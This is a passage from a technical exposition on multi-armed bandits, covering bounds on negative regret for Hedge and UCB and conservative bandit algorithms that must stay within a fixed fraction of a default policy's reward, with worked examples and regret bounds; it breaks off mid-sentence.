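1. At the start all totals are zero, so S₀ = (ln K)/η₀.
2. In every round, S rises by at least the learner's reward. The distribution that the learner has just played is still available, and its value has gone up by exactly that reward. Lowering the learning rate afterwards cannot reduce S, because entropy is never negative.
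3. After n rounds, Sₙ is at most the best arm's total plus (ln K)/ηₙ, because no weighted average exceeds the best total and no entropy exceeds ln K.

The learner's total is therefore at most Sₙ − S₀, which gives

regret ≥ −(ln K) × (1/ηₙ − 1/η₀).

With a constant rate, the bracket is zero, which gives Gofer and Mansour's result. With the falling rate, 1/ηₙ grows as √n, and the right-hand side is at least −½√(n ln K).

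On the 100-round sequence, Hedge gains slightly from the change because its learning rate falls over time. A leads by 10 before round 11 and again before round 71. Hedge puts 99% of its weight on A the first time, when the rate is still high, but only 88% the second time. Its total reward from those two rounds is about 1.11, compared with 1 for either arm. By round 80 Hedge has 42.1 and each arm has 40, so its regret is −2.1, above the theorem's lower bound of −3.7 for that round. B then pulls ahead, and by round 100 Hedge's regret is +1.9.

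For two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, Guzmán and colleagues identify the sequence on which Hedge, with a rate of 1/√t in round t, has the lowest regret. One arm has the higher reward for almost half of the rounds, then the arms have equal rewards for two rounds, then the other arm has the higher reward for the rest. The result requires an even horizon of at least 16. To prove it, they start from an arbitrary sequence and rearrange it step by step, for example by swapping neighbouring rounds, so that no step raises the regret. On the best sequence, Hedge's lead grows in proportion to √n. At 10,000 rounds the lead is about 66, and the upper bound from the inequality above, with this rate, is 69.

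Over those 10,000 rounds, each arm collects about 5,000, while a comparator that switched arms once would collect almost 10,000. Hedge can barely beat the best single arm, so it can collect only slightly more than 5,000. Its shifting regret on this sequence, measured against that comparator, is therefore close to 5,000.

In other problems, the limit on how negative regret can be is useful. Guzmán and colleagues started from a fairness scheme in which a learner combines the predictions of K experts about people from several groups and runs a separate copy of Hedge for each group. Even if every expert is wrong equally often in all groups, the learner's error rates could differ between groups if one copy did worse than its best expert or another did better than its own. Upper and lower limits on each copy's regret keep this difference to at most 1.5√(ln K/m), where m is the size of the smallest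 group. With five experts and 10,000 people in that group, this is 1.9 percentage points.

### When the lead can be large

An algorithm related to Hedge can beat its comparator by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, n. In each round, a forecaster states a probability p that an event will happen and loses ½(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The comparator is the best constant forecast. In an example from Guzmán and colleagues, the event doesn't happen in the first n/2 rounds and happens in all of the last n/2, so the best constant forecast is ½, which loses 1/8 per round.

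Standard FTRL adds up the full loss functions of past rounds. Linearised FTRL needs less computation because it adds up only each loss's slope at the forecast, p − y. In the first half, the forecast soon drops close to 0. The slope is then also close to 0, so the sum of slopes grows slowly. After the change, each slope is close to −1 at first, so the sum quickly returns to zero and changes sign. The forecast passes ¾ within about n/8 rounds.

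Linearised FTRL has regret at most −3n/64 plus a term of order √n. For 10,000 rounds, the main term is about −470. The constant 3/64 comes from two thresholds in the proof, 1/16 and 3/4, which were chosen for convenience. As the thresholds move closer to 0 and 1, the main term approaches −n/8, where n/8 is the total loss of the best constant forecast.

This advantage requires a curved loss function. A learner that spreads its weight over arms earns a weighted average of their rewards. That average is already linear in the weights, so linearising makes no difference and the earlier limits still apply. Guzmán and colleagues end their paper with the open question of which other features of a problem allow a large lead.

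### Bandit feedback

These theorems appear to have no published counterpart for bandit feedback, and such a theorem would be false for UCB. Suppose five arms take turns paying 1, so that arm 0 pays in rounds 1, 6, 11 and so on, and arm 1 pays in rounds 2, 7, 12 and so on. UCB begins by trying each arm once. If it does this in numerical order and breaks ties the same way, it collects 1 in every round. All its averages stay at 1, so the least-played arm always has the highest upper bound, and that arm is also the next to pay. After 10,000 rounds, UCB has collected 10,000, while playing any single arm throughout would have collected 2,000. UCB's regret is then −8,000, and it was already −1 after round 2.

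This is like Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's rigged casino, except that the owner wants the gambler to win. Like their example, it requires a deterministic learner.

The question is harder for Exp3 because it randomises. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that Exp3 is Hedge applied to estimates. In terms of rewards, the estimate for the arm played is its reward divided by the probability of playing it, and the estimate for every other arm is 0. Each estimate is right on average. The proof for Hedge with a constant learning rate still works for the estimates, so Exp3 never earns more than the highest estimated total. But random errors push up the highest of several estimates, so on average the highest estimated total is at least the best arm's true total and may be well above it. The proof therefore allows negative expected regret but does not show that it occurs.

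Exp3 can have negative regret in a single run. It gives every arm some probability in every round, so it could by chance play the paying arm in all 100 rounds of the earlier example and earn 100, compared with B's 60. Hedge can also have negative regret this way if it draws one arm per round instead of collecting the weighted average.

Most existing lower bounds on regret for bandits concern cases where regret is large. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016), for instance, shows that having one arm that is best in every round does not reduce worst-case regret. No learner can have negative regret on such a sequence. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (Gofer and Gilboa, 2020) covers full information and bandit feedback with one model and modified versions of Exp3, but its guarantees also concern how large regret can get.

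The closest result is a step in a proof in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026). The learner has k queries, each of which reveals the best arm in one round. Its regret in a query round can be negative, because the best arm in that round may have a higher reward than the best fixed arm. In the class of problems used for the proof, this difference is on average at most a number p, so the queries can lower the regret by at most kp. The negative regret comes from information that an ordinary bandit algorithm does not have.

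### Overtaking the default

Regret relative to the default can be negative from the first round, because the default is an arm chosen in advance. A learner that has to explore usually starts with positive regret.

In the running example, suppose the learner plays each of the five arms 50 times and then plays only arm 1, the best one. The expected reward over the 250 exploratory rounds is 50 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 115, compared with 125 for the default, so the regret to the default is +10 at round 250. It then falls by 0.1 a round, reaching zero at round 350 and becoming negative afterwards. It is −65 at round 1,000 and −965 at round 10,000. Pseudo-regret stays at 35 from round 250 on.

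The order of exploration changes the learner's regret before round 250 but not at round 250. If the learner starts with arm 1, its regret to the default is −5 at round 50 and returns to zero at round 150, after it has played the default and one of the worse arms. If it starts with the three worse arms, its regret is +15 at round 150. It cannot deliberately choose the better order because it does not yet know which arm is which. The safety rule determines whether it may use an early lead to offset later losses.

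Since regret to the default is pseudo-regret minus nΔ₀, any learner is ahead once its pseudo-regret per round is below the default's gap. If it plays every arm m times and then only the best one, this happens after

n = m × (sum of all the gaps) / Δ₀

rounds, provided exploration is over by then. In the example, that is 50 × 0.7/0.1 = 350.

A smaller gap delays the crossing. Suppose arm 1's mean is only 0.51. The default's gap is then a tenth as large, and the learner needs about 100 times as many plays to tell the two arms apart equally well, so m rises from 50 to 5,000. The sum of the gaps is 0.34. The learner is 1,450 behind the default when exploration ends in round 25,000, and overtakes it at round 170,000. If the default is itself the best arm, the learner can get ahead only by luck.

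These figures assume that the learner picks the right arm after exploring. In the running example, with 50 plays of each arm, arm 1 has the highest average in only about four out of five runs. If the default has the highest average instead, the learner's regret relative to the default stays at +10. If one of the worse arms does, that regret rises by 0.1 in each later round and reaches 985 at round 10,000.

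Even when the learner has picked correctly, a company watching the totals will not notice the crossing when it happens. At round 350, the learner's total has a standard deviation of about 9 from chance alone, which is almost as large as the deficit at round 250. The average lead only exceeds two standard deviations from about round 590.

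## How is safety measured against a default policy?

The usual safety rule for bandits limits how far a learner may be behind the default policy in any round, because a learner that finishes far ahead can still have been too far behind along the way. Wu and colleagues motivate the rule with a fictional company, Zonlex, which needs a lot of cash for its operations and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Its manager is afraid to use a bandit algorithm because such algorithms experiment heavily at first.

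### The constraint and the budget

Let α be the slack, the fraction of the default's reward that the learner may lose. For Zonlex it is 0.1. The cumulative constraint is

sum of the means of the arms played in rounds 1 to t ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t, for every t from 1 to n.

The budget after round t is the left side minus the right side, so the constraint holds as long as the budget never drops below zero. The regret to the default is μ₀t minus the same sum of means, which gives

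budget = αμ₀t − (regret to the default).

The constraint therefore caps regret relative to the default at αμ₀t. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) gives the constraint in both forms. With the running example's default mean of 0.5 and a slack of 0.1, the cap rises by 0.05 a round, to 12.5 after 250 rounds and 500 after 10,000.

### Nine default plays for one trial

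Each play of the default adds αμ₀ = 0.05 to the budget. A play of any other arm changes it by that arm's mean minus 0.45, so arm 1 adds 0.15 and each of the three poor arms subtracts 0.05. The learner isn't given these means, and an untried arm might yield no reward, which would reduce the budget by 0.45. To be sure of staying within the constraint, the learner must therefore play the default nine times first. If the means were known, one default play would be enough before each play of a poor arm.

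In general, an algorithm with slack α must play the default (1 − α)/α times before it first tries another arm. The default's mean reward cancels out, so a slack of 1% requires 99 default plays whatever that mean is.

If every trial earned no reward, the learner could try something new in one round out of ten. Zonlex could get the same rate from an ordinary A/B test on 10% of its traffic, which Wu and colleagues describe as standard practice at internet companies. The budget lets the learner try new things more often when trials go well. For example, if the learner counts the rewards it actually receives and the trial in round 10 earns a reward of 1, the budget rises from 0.45 to 1, enough for two more trials that earn nothing.

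### The same plays in two orders

Suppose the learner plays each of the five arms 50 times, in one of two orders. The first order is the three poor arms, the default, then arm 1. The second is arm 1, the default, then the three poor arms. The table shows totals in mean reward.

| After round | Required total | Poor arms first: total | Budget | Arm 1 first: total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
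| 50 | 22.5 | 20 | −2.5 | 30 | +7.5 |
| 100 | 45 | 40 | −5 | 55 | +10 |
| 150 | 67.5 | 60 | −7.5 | 75 | +7.5 |
| 200 | 90 | 85 | −5 | 95 | +5 |
| 250 | 112.5 | 115 | +2.5 | 115 | +2.5 |

Both orders end with the same total, but the constraint holds throughout only when the learner plays arm 1 first, because its early lead offsets the lower rewards from the poor arms later. If the learner plays the poor arms first, its total after round 1 is 0.4, below the required 0.45, and it does not meet the requirement until round 234.

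The learner cannot tell the two orders apart in advance, so it has to assume that any untried arm might give no reward. Because both orders start with an untried arm, a learner that must be sure of meeting the constraint could not use either.

### Mean rewards or actual rewards

Zonlex pays its bills with the money it receives, so the most natural version of the constraint compares the learner's actual total with what the default would actually have paid. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can guarantee meeting this constraint, because even the best possible policy may be unlucky. If the learner plays arm 1 in the first round, there is a 20% chance that arm 1 pays 0 when the default would have paid 1. To allow for luck, the constraint would need extra slack that grows on the order of √t.

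Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, guarantee a minimum for the actual total, with certainty. This is possible because their default pays the same known amount every time, as a bank deposit might for someone considering shares. Before each trial, their algorithm checks that the total would still be high enough if the trial paid nothing. They also allow a default whose reward varies within a known range, if the lowest possible reward is above zero. Zonlex's page does not qualify, because a visitor who doesn't click pays nothing. After one round, even the default would be below the required 0.45 in half of all runs.

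Wu and colleagues therefore state the constraint in mean rewards when payoffs are random. Their main algorithm satisfies it in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The guarantee does not limit the size of the loss in runs where the constraint is violated. Even when the constraint holds, the money received may be less than required. In the order that starts with arm 1, the budget in mean reward is 2.5 at round 250, but the actual total has a standard deviation of about 8. In about 37% of runs, Zonlex will have received less than the required 112.5 by then.

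Du and colleagues consider any chance of failure unacceptable for some users, such as a start-up that must earn a minimum to make its debt payments. Choosing a tiny δ does not fully solve the problem, because the earlier algorithms' regret bounds grow with ln(1/δ).

A constraint on means is also harder to check, because the learner must rely on the lower ends of its confidence intervals. With the confidence radius used earlier and a horizon of 10,000, an arm that averages 0.6 must be played 52 times before the lower end of its interval rises above zero. Until then, the learner must count each of its plays as earning no reward. To cover 51 such plays, the learner needs the budget from 459 default plays, even though arm 1 has actually been adding to the budget all along.

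### On average over many runs

A weaker version requires only that the total reward be high enough on average over all possible runs. Wu and colleagues derive it from the high-probability version by setting δ = 1/n and tightening the slack to (α − δ)/(1 − δ). For a slack of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this gives about 0.0999. Even if the learner earned nothing in the runs where the guarantee fails, the average would still meet the original requirement.

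A constraint that applies only in expectation still allows individual runs to fall well below the default. Suppose a learner tosses a coin before the first round and then plays either arm 1 or one of the poor arms for the entire run. Its expected reward is 0.5 a round, the same as the default's, so it easily satisfies the constraint, even though it earns 20% less than the default throughout half of all runs. This may not matter to a company that runs hundreds of separate experiments, but it matters to Zonlex, which has only one landing page.

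In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the system, Garcelon and colleagues reject this version because a learner has only one run from which to estimate the average. Their constraint instead applies to the expected reward of the policies the learner actually chose, and must hold with high probability. It is the counterpart of Wu and colleagues' constraint on means. They also warn that playing the default may not rebuild the budget, since earlier exploration may have led to a state from which even the default does badly.

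### At every round, at checkpoints or only at the end

If the constraint applied only at round 250, both orders in the table would pass. Zonlex plans for the next five years. Wu and colleagues consider letting it play the default until the five-year total is safe whatever happens afterwards. With a slack of 10% and no income from the alternatives, that takes four and a half years, leaving six months to experiment freely. A constraint on the final total would also allow those six months to come first, but Zonlex might then have no revenue for half a year, which a company short of cash would not survive.

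In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) consider the every-round constraint often too strict in practice, because a manager is more likely to check the figures every few days. They require the total to be high enough only at regular checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the learner may count the budget it could still build by playing the default until the next one. With a checkpoint every ten rounds, it can try an unknown arm in round 1 and then play the default nine times. This works only if the learner knows the schedule, or at least the shortest possible interval between checkpoints. If a checkpoint could come at any time, the learner has to satisfy the constraint in every round.

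### When the default's mean is unknown

The discussion so far assumes that the learner knows the default's mean. If the learner doesn't know it, the required total is uncertain, and the learner has to allow for the mean being higher than estimated.

*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows how bounding the reward and the requirement separately can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the data put the default's mean between 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner wants to check whether it may play the default. If it uses the lowest value for the reward and 90% of the highest value for the requirement, it gets 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, as though playing the default might use up budget. But the reward and the requirement depend on the same unknown mean, so the play adds a tenth of that mean to the budget, which is at least 0.04.

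Wu and colleagues avoid the error by subtracting the required number of default plays, (1 − α)t, from the number already made, then multiplying the result by an estimate of the mean. Cheng extends the idea to arms that differ from the default but whose means depend on some of the same unknown quantities. In simulations with a slack of 5% and some earlier data on a variety of arms, estimating the difference directly cut the share of rounds in which the learner fell back on the default from 88% to 19%. The constraint was the same in both cases, so most of the original fallbacks resulted from how the learner calculated its estimates.

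### Where zero lies

The cap on losses is a fraction of the default's reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes the cap. If every reward rises by 1, the default's mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the cap rises from 0.05 to 0.15 a round. A poor arm still earns 0.1 a round less than the default, but that loss is now within the cap. Playing the poor arms first broke the constraint in 233 of the 250 rounds on the original scale, but satisfies it in every round on the new one.

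If every reward instead falls by 0.5, the default's mean is zero. The learner is then never allowed to fall behind the default, and playing the default adds nothing to the budget. If the default's mean is negative, the constraint on means makes no sense, because the default itself would fail it. With a mean of −0.5, the constraint would require at least −0.45 a round. Cheng explicitly assumes that the default's mean is not negative, and Kazerouni and colleagues assume that it has a positive minimum.

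A company can set zero at no revenue or at no profit, and the choice changes how large a loss looks as a percentage. If fixed costs equal 80% of revenue, losing 10% of revenue halves the profit. Revenue is a sensible scale for Zonlex because its problem is cash. User ratings, unlike revenue and profit, have no natural zero.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) addresses this problem for learners that show a user two items and see only which one the user prefers. These comparisons reveal differences in utility but not its overall level, so Deb and colleagues score each item by its probability of beating the best available item, which is at most ½. If the default's utility is 1 below the best item's, its score in their model is about 0.27. With a slack of 10%, the required average score is about 0.24, which is the score of an item whose utility is 1.14 below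 the best item's. Adding the same constant to every utility does not change any of these numbers.

When the learner shows items in pairs, the constraint applies to the running total of the better item's score in each pair. Any pair that includes the default is therefore safe, however bad the other item is. The learner can gather information while falling back on the default, but the user still sees the bad item.

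### A loss allowance that grows

Because the cap is proportional to time, a learner that has performed well for a long time can then perform badly for many rounds. After 9,000 default plays, the budget is 450, and the learner could play an arm that pays nothing for the next 1,000 rounds without breaking the constraint. Zonlex would have no revenue during those rounds, although its total would never be more than 10% below the default's. The constraint therefore protects day-to-day operations less than the manager wants. A stage-wise constraint, such as the one in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), prevents such a run because it applies to each round separately.

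The allowance is smallest at the start, when the learner most needs to explore. Cheng's version adds a fixed reserve to the allowance before the first round. A reserve of 0.45 would let the learner try an unknown arm immediately, and a reserve of 7.5 would be just enough for the order that starts with the poor arms. The user has to decide how large a loss to accept, because the reserve only permits losses and gives the learner no information about the arms.

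*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) drops the proportional allowance and requires the expected loss relative to the default to stay bounded or grow no faster than a power of log n. Zonlex's constraint allows a loss of 500 at 10,000 rounds and 5,000 at 100,000, while log n rises by only a quarter. The paper's limit also doesn't change if a constant is added to every reward.

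### Is this safety?

Kazerouni and colleagues call a policy safe if it is guaranteed to perform at least as well as a baseline. The constraint is slightly weaker than their definition, since it lets the learner do worse by the fraction α. They argue that a manager will shut the algorithm down if losses exceed a certain threshold, so it has to stay within that threshold long enough to learn something useful. The rule needs only a record of rewards and a default that people already accept, so nobody has to list in advance what could go wrong. If the default's mean is not negative, the learner always has at least one permitted choice.

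This rule works well when all the harm is lost reward and a later gain can make up for an earlier loss, as with Zonlex's cash over a short period. It works less well when the losses fall on different people. Suppose a hospital applies the rule with a slack of 10% and gives nine patients the standard treatment before it gives one patient an untested drug. The rule protects the hospital's cure rate, but the tenth patient runs the same risk as in a trial without the rule, and the other nine patients' good results cannot make up for any harm to the tenth.

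The standard is also only as good as the default and the reward that measures it. If the default web page makes its money by misleading customers, a learner that stays within 10% of its revenue is safe by this definition, even if it does so by finding a more misleading page.

Always playing the default satisfies the constraint too, as long as the default's mean is not negative. Hu and colleagues note that a learner can also meet their limit by following the default. Such a learner never improves on the default, so Wu and colleagues require the learner to meet the safety constraint while minimizing its regret to the best arm.

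## What does staying close to the default cost in regret?

The safety constraint increases regret because it forces the learner to play the default more often. Each default play adds the default's gap Δ₀ to the regret and, if the default's mean is already known, provides no new information. The increase therefore depends on how many default plays an algorithm needs before it can explore freely. Wu and colleagues analyse two algorithms that need very different numbers of these plays.

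### Saving up first

BudgetFirst plays the default for a fixed number of rounds, t₀, and then runs UCB without further checks. The starting phase has to build enough budget to cover anything UCB might lose later.

Suppose UCB's pseudo-regret over n rounds is at most R with high probability. The best arm is at least as good as the default, so after any round t beyond the starting phase, the learner's total in mean rewards is at least μ₀t − R. The constraint requires (1 − α)μ₀t. The difference is non-negative if αμ₀t ≥ R, and since the left side grows with t, it is enough to check this at the end of the starting phase:

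t₀ = R/(αμ₀), or about √(Kn)/(αμ₀).

K is the number of alternatives to the default, not counting the default itself. In the running example, with four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, a default mean of 0.5 and a slack of 0.1, √(Kn) is 200 and each default play adds 0.05 to the budget, so the starting phase takes 200/0.05 = 4,000 rounds. This phase adds 400 to the regret if the default's gap is 0.1, and 2,000 if the best arm gives a reward of 1 every time.

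These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a lot here. With the confidence radius used earlier, √(2 ln n / m) after m plays, the standard argument gives R = 2√(2Kn ln n), or about 1,700. The starting phase would then last 34,000 rounds, over three times the horizon, so BudgetFirst would never leave the default. It would explore only if the horizon were above about 150,000.

### Checking before every trial

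Conservative UCB, the main algorithm of Wu and colleagues, explores whenever it can afford the next trial. In round t it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for each alternative's mean, raising any lower end below zero to zero. For the default, both ends are the known mean μ₀.
2. It finds the arm with the highest upper end, which is the arm UCB would play.
3. It adds up the lower ends for all the arms it has played so far, once per play, and the lower end for the arm it is considering. Then it subtracts the required total, (1 − α)μ₀t.
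4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the UCB arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

The result in step 3 is a lower confidence bound on the budget. As long as the intervals contain the true means, the real budget is at least this large, so the constraint holds. The algorithm uses the current intervals to value all past plays, so a play counted as worth nothing in round 10 can count for more later, once that arm's interval has narrowed.

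In the running example, the learner makes its first trial in round 10, after nine default plays have built up enough reward to allow it. In round 11 it returns to the default, whatever reward the trial gave, because it still counts the trial as worth nothing. It makes further trials in rounds 20, 30 and 40, and continues at this rate until the lower end of some confidence interval rises above zero.

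The table continues the calculation, assuming for simplicity that each arm's average reward always equals its mean. It uses the same confidence radius as before, and the counts are approximate.

| Round | Default plays | Plays of arm 1 | Plays of each poor arm | Effect of all trials on the budget, by lower ends | Effect by true means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,390 | 1,250 | 52 | 29 | −62 | +3 |
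| 3,030 | 2,605 | 205 | 74 | −130 | +20 |
| 4,710 | 3,650 | 655 | 136 | −182 | +78 |
| 10,000 | 3,650 | 5,520 | 277 | +253 | +786 |

Arm 1's lower end first rises above zero around round 1,390. By round 4,710 the learner has played the default 3,650 times, and it never needs to do so again. Most of these plays were unnecessary because the trials were adding to the budget all along, but the learner's observations could not have shown this at the time.

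Over the 10,000 rounds, the default plays add 365 to the regret and plays of the poor arms add another 166, for a total of about 530. The same UCB rule without the constraint would have a regret of about 184, and always playing the default would have a regret of 1,000. Over a million rounds, the number of default plays rises only to about 5,500, whereas BudgetFirst would need 420,000 default plays.

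### The regret bound and its proof

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has a pseudo-regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor that depends on n, K and δ. UCB has the first term without any constraint. The second term is the price of safety, and apart from L it does not grow with the horizon.

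The proof bounds the number of default plays by looking at the last one, in round τ. If some alternative is better than the default, its upper end is above μ₀, so the default is never UCB's own choice. The learner must therefore have played the default in round τ because the lower bound on the budget was negative. Write N₀ and Nᵢ for the number of earlier plays of the default and of arm i, and λᵢ for the lower end of arm i's interval. Rearranging the failed check gives

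αμ₀N₀ < (1 − α)μ₀ + Σᵢ Nᵢ((1 − α)μ₀ − λᵢ).

The left side is the budget built up by playing the default, and the right side is what the alternatives seem to have used, plus an allowance for one more trial. An upper bound on the right side therefore also limits the number of default plays.

A clearly inferior arm uses little budget because UCB soon stops playing it. It gets about 4L/Δᵢ² plays, and over these it seems to use at most a multiple of L/Δᵢ. A good arm may get thousands of plays, but then its surplus over the required reward grows in proportion to Nᵢ, while the uncertainty about its total grows only as √(LNᵢ). In the simplified calculation for arm 1, once its lower end is positive, the budget it seems to have used is

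4.29√N₁ − 0.15N₁.

This is highest after 205 plays, at 30.7, and reaches zero after 819.

When we combine the two cases, each arm seems to use at most a multiple of L/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}. Dividing by αμ₀ converts this to a number of default plays, and multiplying by Δ₀ gives the regret from those plays. The maximum in the denominator is at least Δ₀/2, so Δ₀ cancels and each arm adds at most a multiple of L/(αμ₀). Summing over the K arms gives the second term of the bound.

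The published proof contains a small error. The lower end of an arm's confidence interval can be two confidence radii below the arm's true mean, because the observed average may be one radius too low and the algorithm then subtracts another. The proof includes only one. Correcting this raises a constant in the detailed bound from 6 to 8 but does not change the bound's order.

The constants make the bound very loose at this scale. In the running example, with L = 2 ln n, even the published version allows 55,000 default plays in 10,000 rounds, while the table shows 3,650. The bound shows how the extra regret grows but is a poor estimate of its size.

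Wu and colleagues also consider two changes to the algorithm:

- **A different fallback.** When the check fails, the learner could play the arm with the highest lower end, which is at least as safe as the default and loses no more regret. They recommend this in practice but argue that it improves regret by at most a constant factor. In the simplified calculation it would make no difference, because arm 1's lower end does not pass 0.5 until the arm has had 1,842 plays, and by then the learner has long stopped using the default.
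- **An unknown default mean.** The learner can estimate the default's mean as it goes along. The published constant rises from 6 to 7, and the order stays the same.

### Comparing the costs

The next table gives the worst-case orders of regret with four alternatives, a default mean of 0.5 and a slack of 0.1, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Order of regret | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
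|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, no constraint | √(Kn) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Conservative UCB | √(Kn) + K/(αμ₀) | 280 | 2,080 |
| BudgetFirst | √(Kn)/(αμ₀) | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The constraint adds 80 to the regret of Conservative UCB at either horizon, but it multiplies the regret of BudgetFirst by 20. A company with a long horizon that uses Conservative UCB therefore increases its regret by only a very small proportion.

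The regret added by the constraint depends on the slack. Over 10,000 rounds, the learning and constraint terms of Conservative UCB's regret bound are equal at a slack of 4%, and below that the constraint term is larger. At 1%, the constraint adds 800 to the bound. If the slack is 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, the learner must play the default 9,999 times, so it can't try another action until the last round.

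### What any algorithm must pay

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For given α, μ₀ and n (with μ₀ not too close to 0 or 1), any algorithm that satisfies the constraint has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least a constant times

max{K/(αμ₀), √(Kn)}.

Conservative UCB matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The √(Kn) term is the usual regret from learning. The K/(αμ₀) term comes from problems in which the safety constraint keeps the learner from exploring enough to find out whether a better arm exists.

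Suppose the slack α is 0.5% and there are n = 10,000 rounds. In one problem, the default has a mean μ₀ of 0.5 and all four alternatives have a mean of 0.46. The default is the best arm, so regret to the best arm equals regret to the default, which the constraint limits to αμ₀n = 25. Four other problems are the same except that, in each, a different alternative has a mean of 0.54. With normally distributed rewards of variance 1, which the proof uses, an algorithm that does well on all of these problems would need to play each alternative more than about 156 times to detect the difference. In the first problem, each of those plays adds 0.04 to the regret, so testing all four alternatives would push it above the limit of 25.

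The learner must therefore test some arm too little. If that arm is the one with a mean of 0.54, a learner that stays with the default loses 0.04 a round, or 400 in total. The proof guarantees a regret of at least about 31, which is lower because the bound must also hold for algorithms that sometimes find the better arm. In general, the gap in this construction is K/(4αμ₀n), which adds up to K/(4αμ₀) over n rounds, so the term does not depend on the horizon.

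The lower-bound argument uses the constraint only at round n, so relaxing it in all other rounds would not improve the worst-case order of the regret. But Wu and colleagues expect the every-round constraint to give much worse results in practice, because it prevents early exploration. The lower bound ignores constant factors, which may matter to a company.

### When the default is nearly the best arm

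If the default is almost as good as the best arm, extra default plays should cost little. The detailed bound for Conservative UCB does not show this, because the best arm alone adds 6L/(αμ₀) to it, however small the default's gap is. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with one that depends on that gap:

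KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)).

They prove upper and lower bounds of this order that match up to logarithms, in addition to the usual √(Kn) term. In the running example, the formula gives 53 instead of 80. With a default gap of 0.01, it gives 13. When Δ₀ is much larger than αμ₀, as in the problems used to prove the earlier lower bound, the formula gives about K/(αμ₀), so the two results agree there.

Their analysis also shows that BudgetFirst saves far more than it needs. The original version builds enough budget to cover UCB's regret over the whole horizon, but UCB's losses come mainly at the start. After m rounds of UCB, its regret is about √(Km). Over the same rounds, the best arm earns (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m more than the constraint requires. The largest possible shortfall is therefore the maximum over m of

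√(Km) − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m,

which is K/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)). In the running example this is 6.7, and 133 default plays cover it, compared with 4,000 in the original version (both without logarithms). The starting phase no longer grows with n.

This calculation assumes that the learner knows the default's gap, which it rarely does before exploring. The learner could instead assume a gap of zero, which makes the phase longest, and play the default 400 times. That number still doesn't depend on the horizon, but if the gap is large, those plays add a lot of regret. Yang and colleagues give a second algorithm that achieves the improved order without knowing the gap. Like Conservative UCB, it uses lower confidence bounds to decide when to explore. They leave open whether their method can also give bounds that grow as log n on a fixed problem.

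### Adversarial rewards

If the alternatives' rewards can be any sequence of values between 0 and 1, confidence intervals are useless, because past rewards give no information about future ones. Wu and colleagues assume that the default's reward is still a fixed, known μ₀ and use a simpler check based on actual rewards. The learner runs a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Before each round, it checks whether its total reward would satisfy the constraint even if the next reward were 0. If not, it plays the default, so the constraint holds with certainty.

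To bound the regret, they again look at the last default play, in round τ. The default rounds have paid exactly μ₀ each. In the other rounds, the standard algorithm's own guarantee says that it has earned at most R_τ less than the default would have, where R_τ is its regret bound. The learner's total before round τ is therefore at least μ₀(τ − 1) − R_τ. But the check failed, so this total was below (1 − α)μ₀τ. It follows that

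αμ₀τ ≤ R_τ + μ₀.

Since R_τ grows only as √(Kτ), this inequality fails once τ exceeds about K/(αμ₀)². The proof counts a full unit of regret for every round up to that point, which gives a penalty of order KL²/(αμ₀)². In the running example, the penalty is 1,600 instead of 80, ignoring logarithms. With δ = 1/n and the constants of the underlying algorithm, published by Gergely Neu in 2015, it is about 90 million, so the guarantee is not useful at ordinary horizons.

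The stochastic proof gives a better bound because the number of default plays is linked to the regret each one adds. A learner needs many default plays only if the default's gap is small, and then each one adds little regret. An adversary can break this link by keeping the alternatives' rewards close to the default's while the learner is trying them, and giving one of them a reward of 1 while the learner is rebuilding its budget. The same argument therefore fails against an adversary, but this does not prove that every algorithm must incur the higher regret. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the higher regret is due to the algorithm, the analysis or the problem itself.

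That question appears to be unresolved. The lower bound of order K/(αμ₀) still applies, since an adversary may draw rewards at random. In the running example, the true order therefore lies between 80 and 1,600. Yang and colleagues improve only the stochastic result. Later work on adversarial rewards mostly changes the problem. Hu and colleagues describe a 2025 result that keeps the expected loss relative to the default constant and regret to the best arm close to √n, but it requires a default policy that plays every arm with positive probability. Following such a policy gives the learner information about all the arms, which playing a single default arm does not. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) obtains similar bounds on both quantities by assuming full information.

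### Constraints on actual rewards

For stochastic rewards, Du and colleagues' GenCB method uses the same check on actual totals, but with UCB as the standard algorithm. It satisfies the constraint on actual rewards in every run, provided the default's reward is a known constant or stays within a known range above zero.

GenCB adds each reward to its budget immediately, while Conservative UCB at first counts every trial of a new arm as zero, so GenCB can explore more often. But its budget also includes rewards that were high only by chance. After a lucky run with a poor arm, GenCB may keep playing that arm until the total of the mean rewards falls below the requirement, even though the total of the actual rewards never does.

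Du and colleagues prove an expected regret of order

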